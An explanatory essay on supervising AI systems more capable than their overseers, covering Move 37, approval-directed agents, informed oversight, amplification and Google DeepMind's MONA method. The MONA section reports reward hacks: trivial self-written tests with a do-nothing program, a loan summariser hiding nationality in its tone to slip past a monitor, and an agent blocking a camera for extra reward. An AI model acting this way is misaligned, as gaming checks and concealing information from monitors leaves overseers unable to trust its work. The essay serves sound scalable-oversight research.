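# Oversight of superhuman actions that look wrong to their overseers

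## Correct actions that their overseers take for mistakes

Overseeing an AI system means judging what it does or proposes to do, and using that judgment to train it or to decide what it may do. The overseer can be a person, a group of people, or another AI system. Oversight works well as long as the overseer can recognise good work. Once the system is better at the task than its overseer, some of its best actions will look like mistakes, and an overseer who goes by appearances will reject them. The best-documented example comes from the board game Go.

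### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program built by Google's research company DeepMind, won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a Korean professional with 18 world titles. Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the player who controls more of the board wins. In the second game, on 10 March, AlphaGo played Black. Move 37 was a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge, meaning that AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above a white stone on the fourth line to press the white stone towards the edge. Shoulder hits are common, but usually closer to the edge. On the fifth line the move lets White take solid territory underneath, and generations of teachers had taught that this was too much to give away. Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten five months earlier, says in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*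 that no experienced human would have played the move.

Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank who was commentating in English, said the next day that the move "really took me by surprise" (American Go E-Journal, *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Games 1 & 2*, 2016). A spectator writing in *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* remembers that Redmond at first suspected the move had been relayed incorrectly. Fan, who was advising the DeepMind team by then, was also puzzled at first, and needed about ten seconds to see how the stone worked with the eighteen black stones already on the board. A review of the film about the match, in American Go E-Journal's *Master/AlphaGo Commentaries*, describes Lee smoking alone on a terrace while AlphaGo moved, so he did not leave the room in reaction to the move. When he came back, he thought for an unusually long time. He told the press afterwards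 that he was speechless, but he was talking about the whole game.

AlphaGo's win does not establish that the move was good, because one win cannot show which of about a hundred black stones earned it. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2026) calls the move decisive and points out that a hundred or so moves later the stone stood exactly where AlphaGo needed it. But Redmond said the day after that he thought Lee had a good chance until the middle of the game, and that AlphaGo edged ahead after Lee played a few slack moves. Analysis by later programs is better evidence, and it mostly favours the move. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a more recent Go program, would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. Daniel Filan, who follows computer Go closely and hosts AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research,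 also says in episode 43 that modern programs rate the move as correct, though not all of AlphaGo's strange moves.

### Where the move came from

AlphaGo used two neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. One proposed moves and the other estimated who would win from a given position. DeepMind first trained them on 30 million moves from games between human experts, until, according to Google's *AlphaGo*, the program could predict the human's move 57 percent of the time. DeepMind then improved them by reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and is adjusted to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. AlphaGo played against versions of itself and was rewarded for winning.

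During a game the program also searched ahead, trying sequences of moves and estimating where each would lead. The search began with moves that a human might play, but according to an account of the match from the University of Toronto, it could override its human-like preferences when it found moves with better results. Redmond had heard from one of the programmers that this happened at Move 37. The move started with a likelihood of something like one in ten thousand and rose to the top as the program worked through the variations.

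Google gave the one-in-ten-thousand figure as the chance that a human would play Move 37, but people often mistake it for a measure of genius. Google gave the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win. Many terrible moves must be just as rare, since experts avoid them too, so the figure shows only that the move was unusual, not whether it was good. It also concerns what a human would choose, whereas an overseer decides what to accept, and people accept many things they would never have thought of. Nobody measured how a panel of professionals would have rated Move 37 if they had seen it as a proposal before AlphaGo played it.

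Developers could train AlphaGo without asking anyone to judge its moves, because the rules of Go determine who has won. Most work, such as planning research or choosing a business strategy, has no rule that determines success, so developers have to get the reward from somewhere else. They can ask an overseer for approval, meaning a rating of how good an action seems, given without seeing its results, or they can use an automatic check that roughly tracks what they want.

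Either source of reward can fail through reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward by behaving in a way that its designer would not want if they understood it. David Lindner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, described a simple case to Filan. A system writes tests for a piece of software, then writes the software, and is rewarded when the software passes the tests. The system learns to write a single trivial test, such as one that checks that the answer for an empty list is zero. It then writes a program that always returns zero, which passes the test and earns a high reward but is useless.

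### Two ways for an overseer to be wrong

An action can be good or bad, and it can look good or bad to the overseer. That makes four cases:

| | Looks good to the overseer | Looks bad to the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| **The action is good** | Correct approval | False rejection |
| **The action is bad** | False approval | Correct rejection |

An overseer makes a false rejection by rejecting a good action or rating it low, and a false approval by accepting a bad action or rating it high. If a grader passes the program that always returns zero, that is a false approval. Vetoing Move 37 would have been a false rejection.

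The match in Seoul also shows how hard it is for overseers to tell a good move that looks wrong from a real mistake. In the first game, AlphaGo's move 102 was a good one that startled Lee, but Redmond, who also held the highest rank, had been expecting something like it. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) records that in the fourth game AlphaGo answered Lee's move 78 with a plain mistake, so the commentators who thought the program had gone wrong were right. In the fifth game, AlphaGo's move 48 reminded Redmond of that mistake. Google's summary of the game mentions an early move that looked like an error but "could have been a creative and effective new move". AlphaGo won the game, but the win did not settle whether it had made an error.

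When overseers can judge actions only by how they look, stricter standards lead them to approve fewer mistakes but reject more correct actions, and laxer standards do the opposite. To reduce both errors, overseers need better information about the actions themselves.

How strict an overseer should be depends partly on how good the system is. If a weak system proposes 100 actions that look like mistakes and 2 of them are good, an overseer who refuses all 100 loses very little. If a much stronger system proposes 100 such actions and 60 are good, the same policy blocks 60 good actions to stop 40 bad ones. That may still be the right policy if a single one of the 40 could do enough damage. But an overseer who learned to distrust strange proposals from weak systems will now be rejecting many more good ones, and won't be able to tell this from how the proposals look.

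Strangeness is also a useful warning sign, so ignoring it is risky. Lindner expects that when a system takes several steps to set up a reward hack, the early steps will usually look odd to a person, who will mark them down without working out their purpose. Penalising odd-looking actions would have prevented AlphaGo's shoulder hit, but on his account it would also catch a good deal of bad behaviour.

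### How unfamiliar an action can be

An unfamiliar action is one that the overseer would not have chosen and cannot at first see the point of. A lot depends on how long "at first" lasts. It is useful to distinguish three degrees, although the division and its labels are a convenience for this discussion and not established terms:

- A recognisable action is one the overseer would not have chosen but accepts more or less on sight.
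- A demonstrable action is one the overseer accepts only after an explanation, or after seeing it played out.
- An opaque action is one whose merit the overseer cannot be brought to see at all.

Filan thinks Move 37 does not deserve its reputation for being far beyond human understanding. He points to the video of the game, in which Lee comes back to the table, sits down and thinks hard, rather than acting as if his opponent had just blundered. The commentators call the move unusual but seem to get the idea once it is on the board. On Filan's reading, they did not take it for a blunder, though they also did not see why it would be the best move.

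This is hard to reconcile with Hassabis's recollection that professional commentators initially thought the move was a mistake. Some hearsay supports him. In *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a players' forum thread started by emeraldemon, one participant had seen comments that Chinese professionals laughed at a move that was probably this one. The accounts are easier to reconcile if the disbelief was brief. A commentator can check the relay for an error and, a minute later, be explaining the move's purpose. Fan's ten seconds are consistent with that. Move 37 was therefore close to recognisable for top professionals, given a little time. An overseer who has to rate thousands of actions an hour might not have spent even ten seconds on it.

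Filan's better examples come from the opening, where Go programs have overturned much of what players believed. He describes a player who meets a move that looks bad and appears to have an obvious punishment. The player tries the punishment, and the program replies with something the player had not considered. After this has happened two more times, the player begins to suspect that the punishment never worked and that the original move was better than it looked. Filan says that looking ahead ten moves is often enough to see this, in a game that typically lasts about 200.

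A program can convince a player that opening moves like these are good by showing that the player's best objection fails. If it only announced a 60 percent chance of winning, the player would have a reason to defer to it but wouldn't understand the move. The demonstration also has to include the strongest replies, because a program that chose the opponent's replies could make a bad opening look fine by choosing weak ones. When two AI systems argue over a move before a weaker judge, one of them has a reason to bring up the strongest replies.

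Professional opinion did shift in this way after 2016. Google DeepMind (2017) collected statements from leading players, one of whom said that no move was now impossible to play. Commenting on one of the program's games against itself in *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, Fan still felt he had to assure readers that White's twentieth move was not a misprint.

How unfamiliar an action looks depends on the overseer as much as on the action. Filan guesses that a strong amateur would not have rated Move 37 highly, while a top professional in March 2016 might have. This difference affects whether a system trained on people's approval could ever have learned to play it. With a better overseer, or the same overseer given more time or better tools, some opaque actions become demonstrable and some demonstrable ones become recognisable.

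Go has few truly opaque moves, because a sceptic can always play the position out and count the score. Someone who does this a hundred times and loses every time may reasonably come to accept a move without ever understanding it. But they are then trusting a record of results, which is possible only where results are easy to collect.

### The particle accelerator

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and backs it with an argument about physics that no human can follow. The overseers can approve the design and see whether it has good consequences, or they can refuse because they do not understand it. If they refuse, Christiano says, they will be "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

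Signing off on the accelerator treats it as an experiment. This is sensible if overseers would discover a bad design early enough to matter and before it did anything irreversible. AlphaGo could only lose a game by making a bad move, but a large accelerator takes years to build, and if the design does something besides accelerate particles, people who couldn't follow the argument for it would struggle to notice. They can learn little from the argument itself, because a sound proof and clever nonsense look much the same to someone who can't follow them.

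Refusing is safer on any single occasion, but the losses add up, because the overseers give up this design and every later one that relies on the same physics. Other laboratories may also build the designs that these overseers reject because they cannot follow them. Christiano thinks that competitive pressure is, in some sense, the only reason there is a problem. People who could take things slowly would wait until they understood, but others are not waiting, and whoever moves faster tends to end up with more.

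According to Christiano, it is easy to say what you want from a weak system, which is for it to do something that looks good to you. That answer no longer works for a system much more capable than its overseers, and someone has to decide what it would mean to be content with behaviour that no human understands. His proposal at the time was to strengthen the overseer through iterative amplification, in which a person judges the system with the help of several copies of its current version. As training improves the system, it also improves these assistants. Iterative amplification is an early example of scalable oversight, the search for methods that let weaker overseers reliably supervise more capable systems. If it worked, the assistants would make the accelerator design demonstrable by breaking the physics into pieces that the overseer could check. Christiano presented this as a hope, and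 it depends on the assistants remaining trustworthy at every stage of training.

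## Approving actions before their results are known

Before he described the particle accelerator, Christiano had proposed a type of AI system that chooses actions based only on its overseer's approval. He made the proposal in a December 2014 essay, which also appears as *Approval directed agents* on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment. For each possible action, the system estimates the rating that the overseer would give after considering the action at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

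For most of these actions, the system predicts the overseer's rating instead of asking for it. It bases the prediction either on examples or on a description of the overseer. In one version, it predicts the score from 0 to 1 that the overseer would give the action if they understood the situation and had a few hours to think.

### Between copying the overseer and pursuing a goal

A goal-directed system chooses actions by their expected results. In chess, it plays the move most likely to win, whatever anyone thinks of that move. An approval-directed system plays the move that its overseer would think best after long study. If the overseer would misjudge the position even then, this system plays a worse move.

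Christiano accepts this drawback because he expects such a system's failures to be milder. The system picks whatever actions it predicts the overseer will rate highly, so it has no reason to act now to influence later ratings. If a bored overseer rates actions carelessly, the result is probably a lacklustre system rather than a hostile one. If the system turns out to be smarter than the overseer expected, Christiano says, the only problem is that it can't use all its intelligence to devise excellent plans. He calls this a serious problem, but says people can fix it by trial and error.

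Approval also differs from imitation. An imitator does what the overseer would have done, so a system that imitated human Go players would almost never have played Move 37. An approval-directed system can play a move that its overseer would never have thought of, as long as the overseer would rate it above every alternative. This is harder than being acceptable. Commentators who found Move 37 reasonable, but did not see why it was best, might have rated an ordinary move higher.

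Christiano says that the quality of the decisions is limited by whichever is less capable, the system or the overseer, because the system acts only when an action looks good to both. This limit can be high, because the overseer in the rule is hypothetical and can think for much longer than a real person could, with powerful computers and many assistants. The overseer can also judge smaller decisions. In chess, it could rate the program's choices about which lines to explore, as well as its final move. If the program makes billions of such choices a second and the hypothetical overseer thinks hard about each one, the whole system can be much smarter than the overseer.

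A system can also propose far more actions than a person could. If the overseer can pick out the best one, the two together will do better than the overseer alone. This works only if judging an action is easier than inventing it.

The scale of the ratings also matters, because the system may be unsure how the overseer would rate an action. Christiano imagines a system deciding whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1 percent chance of collapsing. The system thinks the overseer knows whether the bridge is safe. If the overseer gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the system crosses. If the overseer instead gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0.95 to a detour and minus 100 to a collapse, crossing has an expected rating of minus 0.01, so the system takes the detour. Heavy penalties protect against disasters, but they also discourage a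 system from proposing an unfamiliar action when it is only fairly sure that the overseer would see its merit.

### Whether judging is easier than inventing

Some work is clearly easier to check than to do. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the examples of a Sudoku puzzle, which takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check, and a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to build but which anyone can quickly try out. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) adds computer code, which people can run, and mathematical proofs, which they can check with proof assistants such as Lean. Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that when a program is too large for a person to review reliably, they can confirm a possible bug that a second AI system points out much more easily than they could have found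 it.

The website also shows the limits of the idea. A visitor who tries it out learns whether the pages load, but not whether an attacker could break in. Someone who hires a contractor to write part of an app has the same problem, because the app can work perfectly and still have security holes.

Judging a solution is sometimes harder than producing one. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops running, but no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. When there are many good answers and overseers need only one, they can do without such a method by sending back a confusing program and asking for a clearer one. This is the usual reply to the problem, but it doesn't work when the best answer is the confusing one.

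jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, gives a case in which the system has a correct answer and the overseer can't confirm it. The system solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions, but hands over only part of the grid. The overseer wants to know whether this part belongs to a complete solution. Overseers who are better at Sudoku than the system can find solutions of their own, but most of those won't match the part they were given.

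A comment on Arbital's *Informed oversight* points out that the system can justify its answer here, and that it isn't hard to give it a reason to do so. Once it shows the rest of the grid, anyone can check the answer. The comment contrasts this with another of jessicat's examples, in which the overseer wants cat pictures with no hidden messages. A system could prove that a picture contains a message by revealing it, but there is no short proof that a picture is clean. The partial Sudoku is a demonstrable action in the sense used earlier, while the clean picture is close to opaque, even though it isn't intellectually difficult.

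John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks much depends on whether solutions are easy to check. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, his best guess is that Christiano believes they generally are, which would make it workable to delegate almost anything. Wentworth disagrees, citing flaws in ordinary household goods that buyers don't spot. Other researchers reply that the claim was only that checking is easier than making, and that a buyer who can't spot a refrigerator's flaws probably couldn't build a better one.

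Judging is easier than inventing, which is a good reason to buy a refrigerator rather than design one. For the same reason, overseers will do better by delegating than by working alone. But approval-directed systems also need the overseers' ratings to put the best action at the top, and that doesn't follow from judging being easier.

### When the overseer's rating is good enough

jessicat considers how good an overseer's ratings have to be. The overseer wants to maximise some value, U, and the system proposes an action and receives the overseer's rating of it as a reward. The system does its best for the overseer if the rating is an "efficient" estimate of U relative to the system, which means roughly that the system cannot predict in which direction the rating is wrong. The overseer can still make large mistakes, as long as the system knows nothing that would correct them. Christiano has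 discussed the same problem under the name "adequate oversight".

When the overseer's ratings are only approximately right, the loss from following them is limited. Let O(a) be the value that the overseer expects from action a, and S(a) the value that the better-informed system expects. If O(a) and S(a) never differ by more than ε, the action with the highest O(a) is at most 2ε worse than the best action, by the system's estimates. The worst case arises when the overseer overrates the chosen action by ε and underrates the best one by ε. For example, if the two values never differ by more than 3 points out of 100, following the overseer loses at most 6 points. Only errors that change the ranking matter, so an overseer who rates every action 20 points too low still chooses the best one.

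The two estimates are likely to be far apart for unfamiliar actions. In the invented example below, each plan either succeeds or fails, and the numbers are the estimated chances of success.

| Plan | System's estimate | Overseer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar plan | 70% | 70% |
| Unfamiliar plan | 90% | 50% |
| Plan with a hidden flaw | 20% | 80% |

In a choice between the first two plans, the system gives the unfamiliar one a 90 percent chance of success, based on a long argument that the overseer can't follow. The overseer gives it 50 percent, and both give the familiar plan 70 percent. An approval-directed system therefore carries out the familiar plan, even though it estimates that the unfamiliar one is 20 percentage points more likely to succeed. Helping the overseer changes this decision only if it raises their estimate for the unfamiliar plan above 70 percent, so a rise to 65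 percent would make no difference.

Training makes the loss harder to notice. If developers use the overseer's ratings as the reward in reinforcement learning, the system gets a higher reward for the familiar plan and becomes less likely to propose the unfamiliar one. After enough training, the overseer may never see such a plan, and so have no chance to reconsider.

Adding the third plan produces a false approval. The overseer doesn't know about the flaw, so the plan with a 20 percent chance of success gets the highest rating. In both cases the system has information that the overseer lacks.

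An overseer that is smarter than the system may still lack information the system has about an action's value. jessicat gives the example of a one-way function, which is quick to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose the system picks an input, runs the function and shows the overseer only the output, which is valuable if the input began with 111. The system can check this because it chose the input, but even a much more intelligent overseer can't work it out from the output.

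### Giving the overseer what the system knows

Christiano calls the general remedy informed oversight, which means that the overseer should be able to find out everything the system knows about how good a proposed action is. Access to the same raw data isn't enough, because someone who watches every bit that passes through a computer network may still miss an attack that a trained system would recognise.

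An easier policy would be to give a low rating to anything the overseer doesn't understand. When someone suggested this to Christiano, he objected, as he had with the particle accelerator, that the overseer would lose every action that works well for reasons that are hard to discover. Strengthening the overseer may not help until the system is much more capable as well, and by then it will have found more sophisticated actions that work for even more obscure reasons. He also doubted that the policy has a clear meaning, because any action has some consequences that people understand and many that they don't.

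One way to inform overseers is to show them the system's reasoning along with its proposed action. This would be enough in the one-way function example, because the overseers would see which input the system had chosen. But jessicat notes that they would then have to understand something about how the system's mind is built, and jessicat would prefer a solution that didn't depend on this.

Another way is to have the system explain itself. Christiano suggested rewarding the system for the overseer's rating plus a measure of how informative its explanation is. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that a good explanation sometimes lowers the rating. Explaining a correct but unfamiliar action well also raises its rating, but revealing the flaw in the plan with the hidden flaw lowers it, so the system may get more reward by leaving the flaw out. Such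 explanations should therefore help more against false rejections than against false approvals.

### Amplification and the AlphaGo Zero comparison

Iterative amplification is Christiano's main proposal for producing an overseer who knows enough. He explained it in October 2017 by comparing it with AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that learned without records of human games. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, he describes how that program improves by repeating a cycle:

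1. The program makes a quick guess about which moves are promising, and a second quick guess about who will win.
2. It uses these guesses to guide a slower search of 1,600 steps, which picks a better move than the quick guess would have.
3. Training adjusts the quick guess to predict what the search will choose.
4. The improved guess makes the next search stronger, and the cycle starts again.

In amplification, the quick guess becomes an AI system that answers questions or chooses actions, and the search becomes a slower process that calls the system many times. This process might break a question into parts, have the system answer each one, and combine the answers. The system is then trained to produce the combined answer directly.

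Move 37 became AlphaGo's top choice only during its search. AlphaGo Zero's training would then have adjusted the quick guess towards the search's result, so that a similar move would have been rated higher from the start the next time. If amplification works, the overseer's judgment improves in the same way, and the next version of the system can recognise an unfamiliar plan's merits more quickly. In the invented example, the overseer's estimate for the unfamiliar plan would rise from 50 percent towards 90, and the estimate for the flawed plan would fall.

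The comparison is weakest on the source of the corrections. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that a simulated game of Go has a winner even when both players move at random, so the program always gets some information beyond its own evaluations. A process that breaks questions into parts has no such outside check. If the assistants share a mistaken belief about physics, consulting more of them won't necessarily expose it. Another participant agreed that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded in this respect and more likely to be stable.

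Christiano thinks that letting a system think for longer may make it both smarter and better aligned, meaning closer to what its overseers want, as long as it starts out close enough. The training step could also introduce faults that were not in the slower process, and preventing this may take a lot of resources. In 2017 Christiano guessed that the chance of the basic strategy eventually working for the leading systems of a certain type was perhaps as high as 50 percent. A commenter who was also sympathetic to the approach was much more pessimistic about a narrow version of it. He guessed that there was only a 5 percent chance that building a safe system this way would take at most twice as long as building an unrestricted one, and a 60 percent chance that it would take at most 100 times as long.

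Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, writes in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that Christiano's answers to individual objections seemed to make other difficulties worse. He says he could not see any one concrete version of the scheme that worked as a whole.

### How well informed is well informed enough?

Christiano has also tried to define the condition that an overseer produced by amplification would need to meet, which he calls ascription universality. "Ascription" means inferring from a computation's behavior what it could be said to believe. For example, if a chess program sacrifices a queen, an observer who assumes that it is trying to win can ascribe to it the belief that the sacrifice will help it win. An overseer is universal if, for any computation up to some level of complexity, the overseer's beliefs are better informed than any that an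 observer could reasonably ascribe to the computation.

To say what "better informed" means, Christiano takes the viewpoint of whoever is deciding whether to trust the overseer. Let E be that person's expectation and E₁ the overseer's. For any bounded quantity X, such as the value of a plan, the condition is

E[X | Φ] = E[E₁[X] | Φ]

where Φ is any reasonably simple fact about what the overseer and the system each believe. In words, the person continues to trust the overseer even after learning that the system disagrees. If the overseer expects the unfamiliar plan to score 50 and the system expects 90, the person should still expect about 50.

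That would be a bad policy in the example above, where the system's higher estimate came from an argument the overseer couldn't follow. But it makes sense for a universal overseer, who would already have taken that argument into account. A good argument would have raised the rating, so if the rating is still 50, the overseer has a reason the system missed. Similarly, if a system designs a computer with a back door that would let an attacker take control, a universal overseer will know about the back door.

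Even a universal overseer would sometimes reject a good action. Christiano accepts that a system can get lucky by assuming something that the overseer considers silly but that turns out to be true. Universality rules out only losses that someone could have expected in advance.

The hardest cases for universality are methods that work although nobody can say why. Christiano describes a forecasting program that fills in a large table of numbers under certain constraints and reads its prediction off one entry. Its forecasts might be excellent even if the argument for trusting them is harder to find than the program, is too long to present, or doesn't exist. A universal overseer can't ignore such a program. The overseer has to infer from the program's past success that it works, which carries its own risks, and then work out what the other numbers in the table imply about the world.

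Christiano thinks a sufficiently careful reasoner could probably do this, but he calls the discussion speculative. He considers several practical designs, including amplification with tools for examining the inside of a neural network, and thinks none of them is plausibly universal without an additional mechanism. If the particle accelerator depended on physics that a system had found in this way, the overseers might still be unable to judge the design, even with amplification as he describes it.

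## The MONA method, which trains only on what overseers can foresee

Christiano described how an approval-directed system would choose its actions. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma, Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned a version of this idea into a reinforcement learning method and tested it. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The optimization is myopic, or short-sighted, because training adjusts each action only by the reward for that action. Any concern for the future has to come from an overseer, who rates how useful the action looks for what comes later.

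The method is meant for cases where overseers wrongly approve an action and nobody notices. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by watching for bad behaviour and changing the reward when they see some, which fails once a system finds strategies that its overseers can't judge. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in a blog post also titled *MONA*, compare the overseers' understanding to a spotlight at night. Scalable oversight is meant to widen the lit area, while MONA removes the system's incentive to leave it. The drawback is that the system also won't learn very good plans that no overseer can follow.

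### Where the foresight comes from

A system trained by reinforcement learning acts in steps. A step might be a move in a game, a turn in a conversation or an hour of work on a computer. Let rₜ be the reward at step t. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the system towards the action that maximises

rₜ + E[γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …]

where the sum runs to the end of the task, E is the average over the ways the task could go if the system carries on, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that can make later rewards count for less.

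The second term lets training reinforce an action that gets no reward itself but leads to high rewards later. AlphaGo learned to value moves whose benefits came much later because a win counted towards the moves that led to it. For the same reason, a system can learn to weaken a test that it will take later. It finds the connection by trial and error during training, whether or not an overseer sees it.

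A fully myopic system maximises rₜ alone. It may still behave as if it had plans, just as language models trained only to predict the next word can write coherent paragraphs, but its training doesn't reward preparation. MONA adds the overseer's approval, Aₜ, so the system maximises

rₜ + Aₜ

Here rₜ is the immediate reward, and Aₜ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. In Go, the immediate reward is zero for every move before the game ends, so a program trained with MONA would learn almost everything from Aₜ.

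The invented numbers below show the difference for the system from the first section that writes its own software tests.

| First step | Rating of the tests | Reward for the software | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Trivial tests | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning compares the totals, so the system learns to write trivial tests. When MONA trains the first step, it compares only the ratings of the tests, so the system learns to write thorough ones. The overseer doesn't have to realise that the trivial tests are preparation for a hack, as long as they look slightly worse than thorough ones.

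Farquhar and colleagues state this as a theorem about incentives, using a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to whatever it affects. A system has a "control incentive" over a quantity if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that quantity, to a reward that training credits to that action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, these chains run through every later state of the world and every later reward. In MONA, they run only through the action's immediate result, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval of it. Training therefore gives the system no reason to control later states or rewards, including later approval.

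Training with MONA can still reward a system for making its present action look good. A chatbot that tells users what they already believe can get a high rating for a single reply, and MONA does not prevent this. Farquhar and colleagues call this single-step reward hacking. They call a hack multi-step if it needed at least two steps, none of which was enough alone. They consider it progress if only single-step hacks remain, because a single step gives a system fewer ways to mislead an overseer, and developers can limit the damage by keeping steps small.

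The paper also proves two results about how well a MONA system could perform. If the approval equals the future reward that the best possible play would earn, MONA finds the best possible play. This is of little practical help, since an overseer with such perfect foresight would never make a false rejection. If the approval instead equals the reward an expert could expect to earn by taking over after the action, the system does at least as well as the expert. Unlike an imitator, it can also do better, because it picks whichever action would leave the expert in the best position.

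### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues designed three tasks in which reward hacking increases the reward. Two of them have two steps and use Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. Both training methods gave the system the same rewards and differed only in whether they passed the reward for the second step back to the first.

In the programming task, the system reads a problem, writes ten tests and then writes a program. A language model rates each test's validity and correctness, but is not told to consider whether the tests cover the problem. The program's reward is the share of the system's own tests that it passes, minus a small penalty for length. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They measured real quality with separate tests not used in training.

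After about 500 rounds of training, the ordinary reinforcement learning system was writing trivial tests. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA system wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten training runs per method, ordinary reinforcement learning earned more reward but produced programs that did worse on the separate tests.

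Filan asked Lindner why MONA didn't also produce trivial tests, since they are correct and should get full marks. Lindner replied that if the ratings were equal, training wouldn't push the system either way. But he thinks the language model that rated the tests gave slightly higher ratings to more comprehensive ones, despite its instructions. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. MONA's success here therefore probably depended on an overseer with a vague sense that repeating a test ten times is odd. Lindner considers this a fair model of a human overseer, but the same vague sense would also lead an overseer to give a lower rating to a good action that looked odd.

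The programming task also allowed a single-step hack. The system sometimes wrote programs that listed every test input with its expected answer. These programs were long, so the length penalty removed the incentive to write them.

In the loan task, the system summarises an invented loan application, then accepts or rejects the applicant from that summary alone. The researchers generated the data so that the right answer is always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Cash flow predicts the right answer 70 percent of the time. The researchers wanted the system to ignore nationality, so a second model penalised any summary that mentioned or hinted at it. A right decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

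Ordinary reinforcement learning beat that score, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the system did much worse, which showed that it had been using nationality. It seems to have passed the information on through the tone of its summaries. In one pair, it described a Welsh teacher as having "a very low debt-to-income ratio" and an English teacher with the same income and expenses as having very little to spare. The MONA system scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference to its score.

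In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the system still hid the information in its tone. They think Gemini already tended to avoid mentioning nationality. Filan wondered why the MONA system didn't learn to read traces of nationality that had got into its summaries by accident, since this would have raised its reward in the second step. Lindner thought it might learn to do so with stronger training.

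The last task, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a small grid. The system should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. Each box earns 1 point, so the system can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. The researchers based approval on a program that only ever pushes in one box. Blocking the camera doesn't help such a program, so blocking earned no approval. The system learned to block the camera under ordinary reinforcement learning but not under MONA. When the researchers started with a system that always blocked the camera, MONA training removed the habit, which shows that MONA does more than keep a system from discovering a hack.

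The team also built an auction task, but ordinary reinforcement learning never converged on the collusion they were looking for, so the task couldn't test MONA.

These experiments support the claim that MONA prevents some hacks that overseers miss, but they provide little evidence about how much useful performance it sacrifices. In all three tasks, the extra reward that ordinary reinforcement learning earned came from a hack or from forbidden information. None of the tasks included a good strategy that the overseer would have underrated, so they didn't test whether MONA would wrongly reject a move like Move 37.

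### Letting outcomes back in

MONA relies on overseers rating actions without seeing the results. Developers will be tempted to relax this rule, because overseers who saw the results would rate actions more accurately.

Farquhar and colleagues tried one way of relaxing it in the loan task. After the system wrote a summary, a frozen copy of the model, which training no longer changed, made the loan decision. The reward for that decision served as the approval for the summary. This stopped the system from coordinating with its later self. But it learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy, so the hack returned even though training still optimized only one step ahead.

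The paper sets out six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves actions that would help them do so.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the system carries on, without seeing what the system does next.
3. The overseer hands the prediction to someone better at it, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen.
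4. The overseer finishes the task in a realistic simulator, or in the real world, and bases the approval on the result.
5. The system finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer bases the approval on the result.
6. The system finishes the task in the real world, and the overseer calculates the approval just as ordinary reinforcement learning would.

An overseer who considers only how they would finish the task will reject a good action if they couldn't make use of it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect it will often be better to predict how useful the action will be if the system finishes the task, as the raters in their main experiments did.

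A prediction market could help overseers recognise the value of more actions, but it can also reintroduce hacks. In the loan task, traders might notice that a summary gives away the applicant's nationality and bet that it will earn a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary because of its high price, without knowing the reason for that price. If overseers finish the task themselves, the system can gain by nudging them into completing a hack without realising it. Using a simulator that the system controls prevents only hacks that depend on something the simulator leaves out. If the system plays out the real task and the overseer copies the usual reinforcement learning calculation, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

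Moving down this list makes high ratings more likely for good unfamiliar actions, but also for successful hacks. For example, the overseers of Christiano's particle accelerator might learn from a good prediction market that the accelerator would probably meet its specification, but not what else it would do.

The rule is somewhat flexible about very short-term results. In the comments on Farquhar and colleagues' blog post, Shah recommends letting the overseer of a computer-using system see the immediate consequence of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. He thinks this is safe and would prevent many silly mistakes.

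Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, began to test different kinds of approval. He first used data released by the DeepMind team to confirm the original result: ordinary reinforcement learning hacked the reward 91.5 percent of the time, while MONA never did and behaved as intended 99.9 percent of the time. That version of MONA took its approval from a program with access to the intended solution, so Heath replaced it with approval learned from examples. One simple model estimated the chance that an action was part of intended behaviour, another the chance that it was part of a hack, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second.

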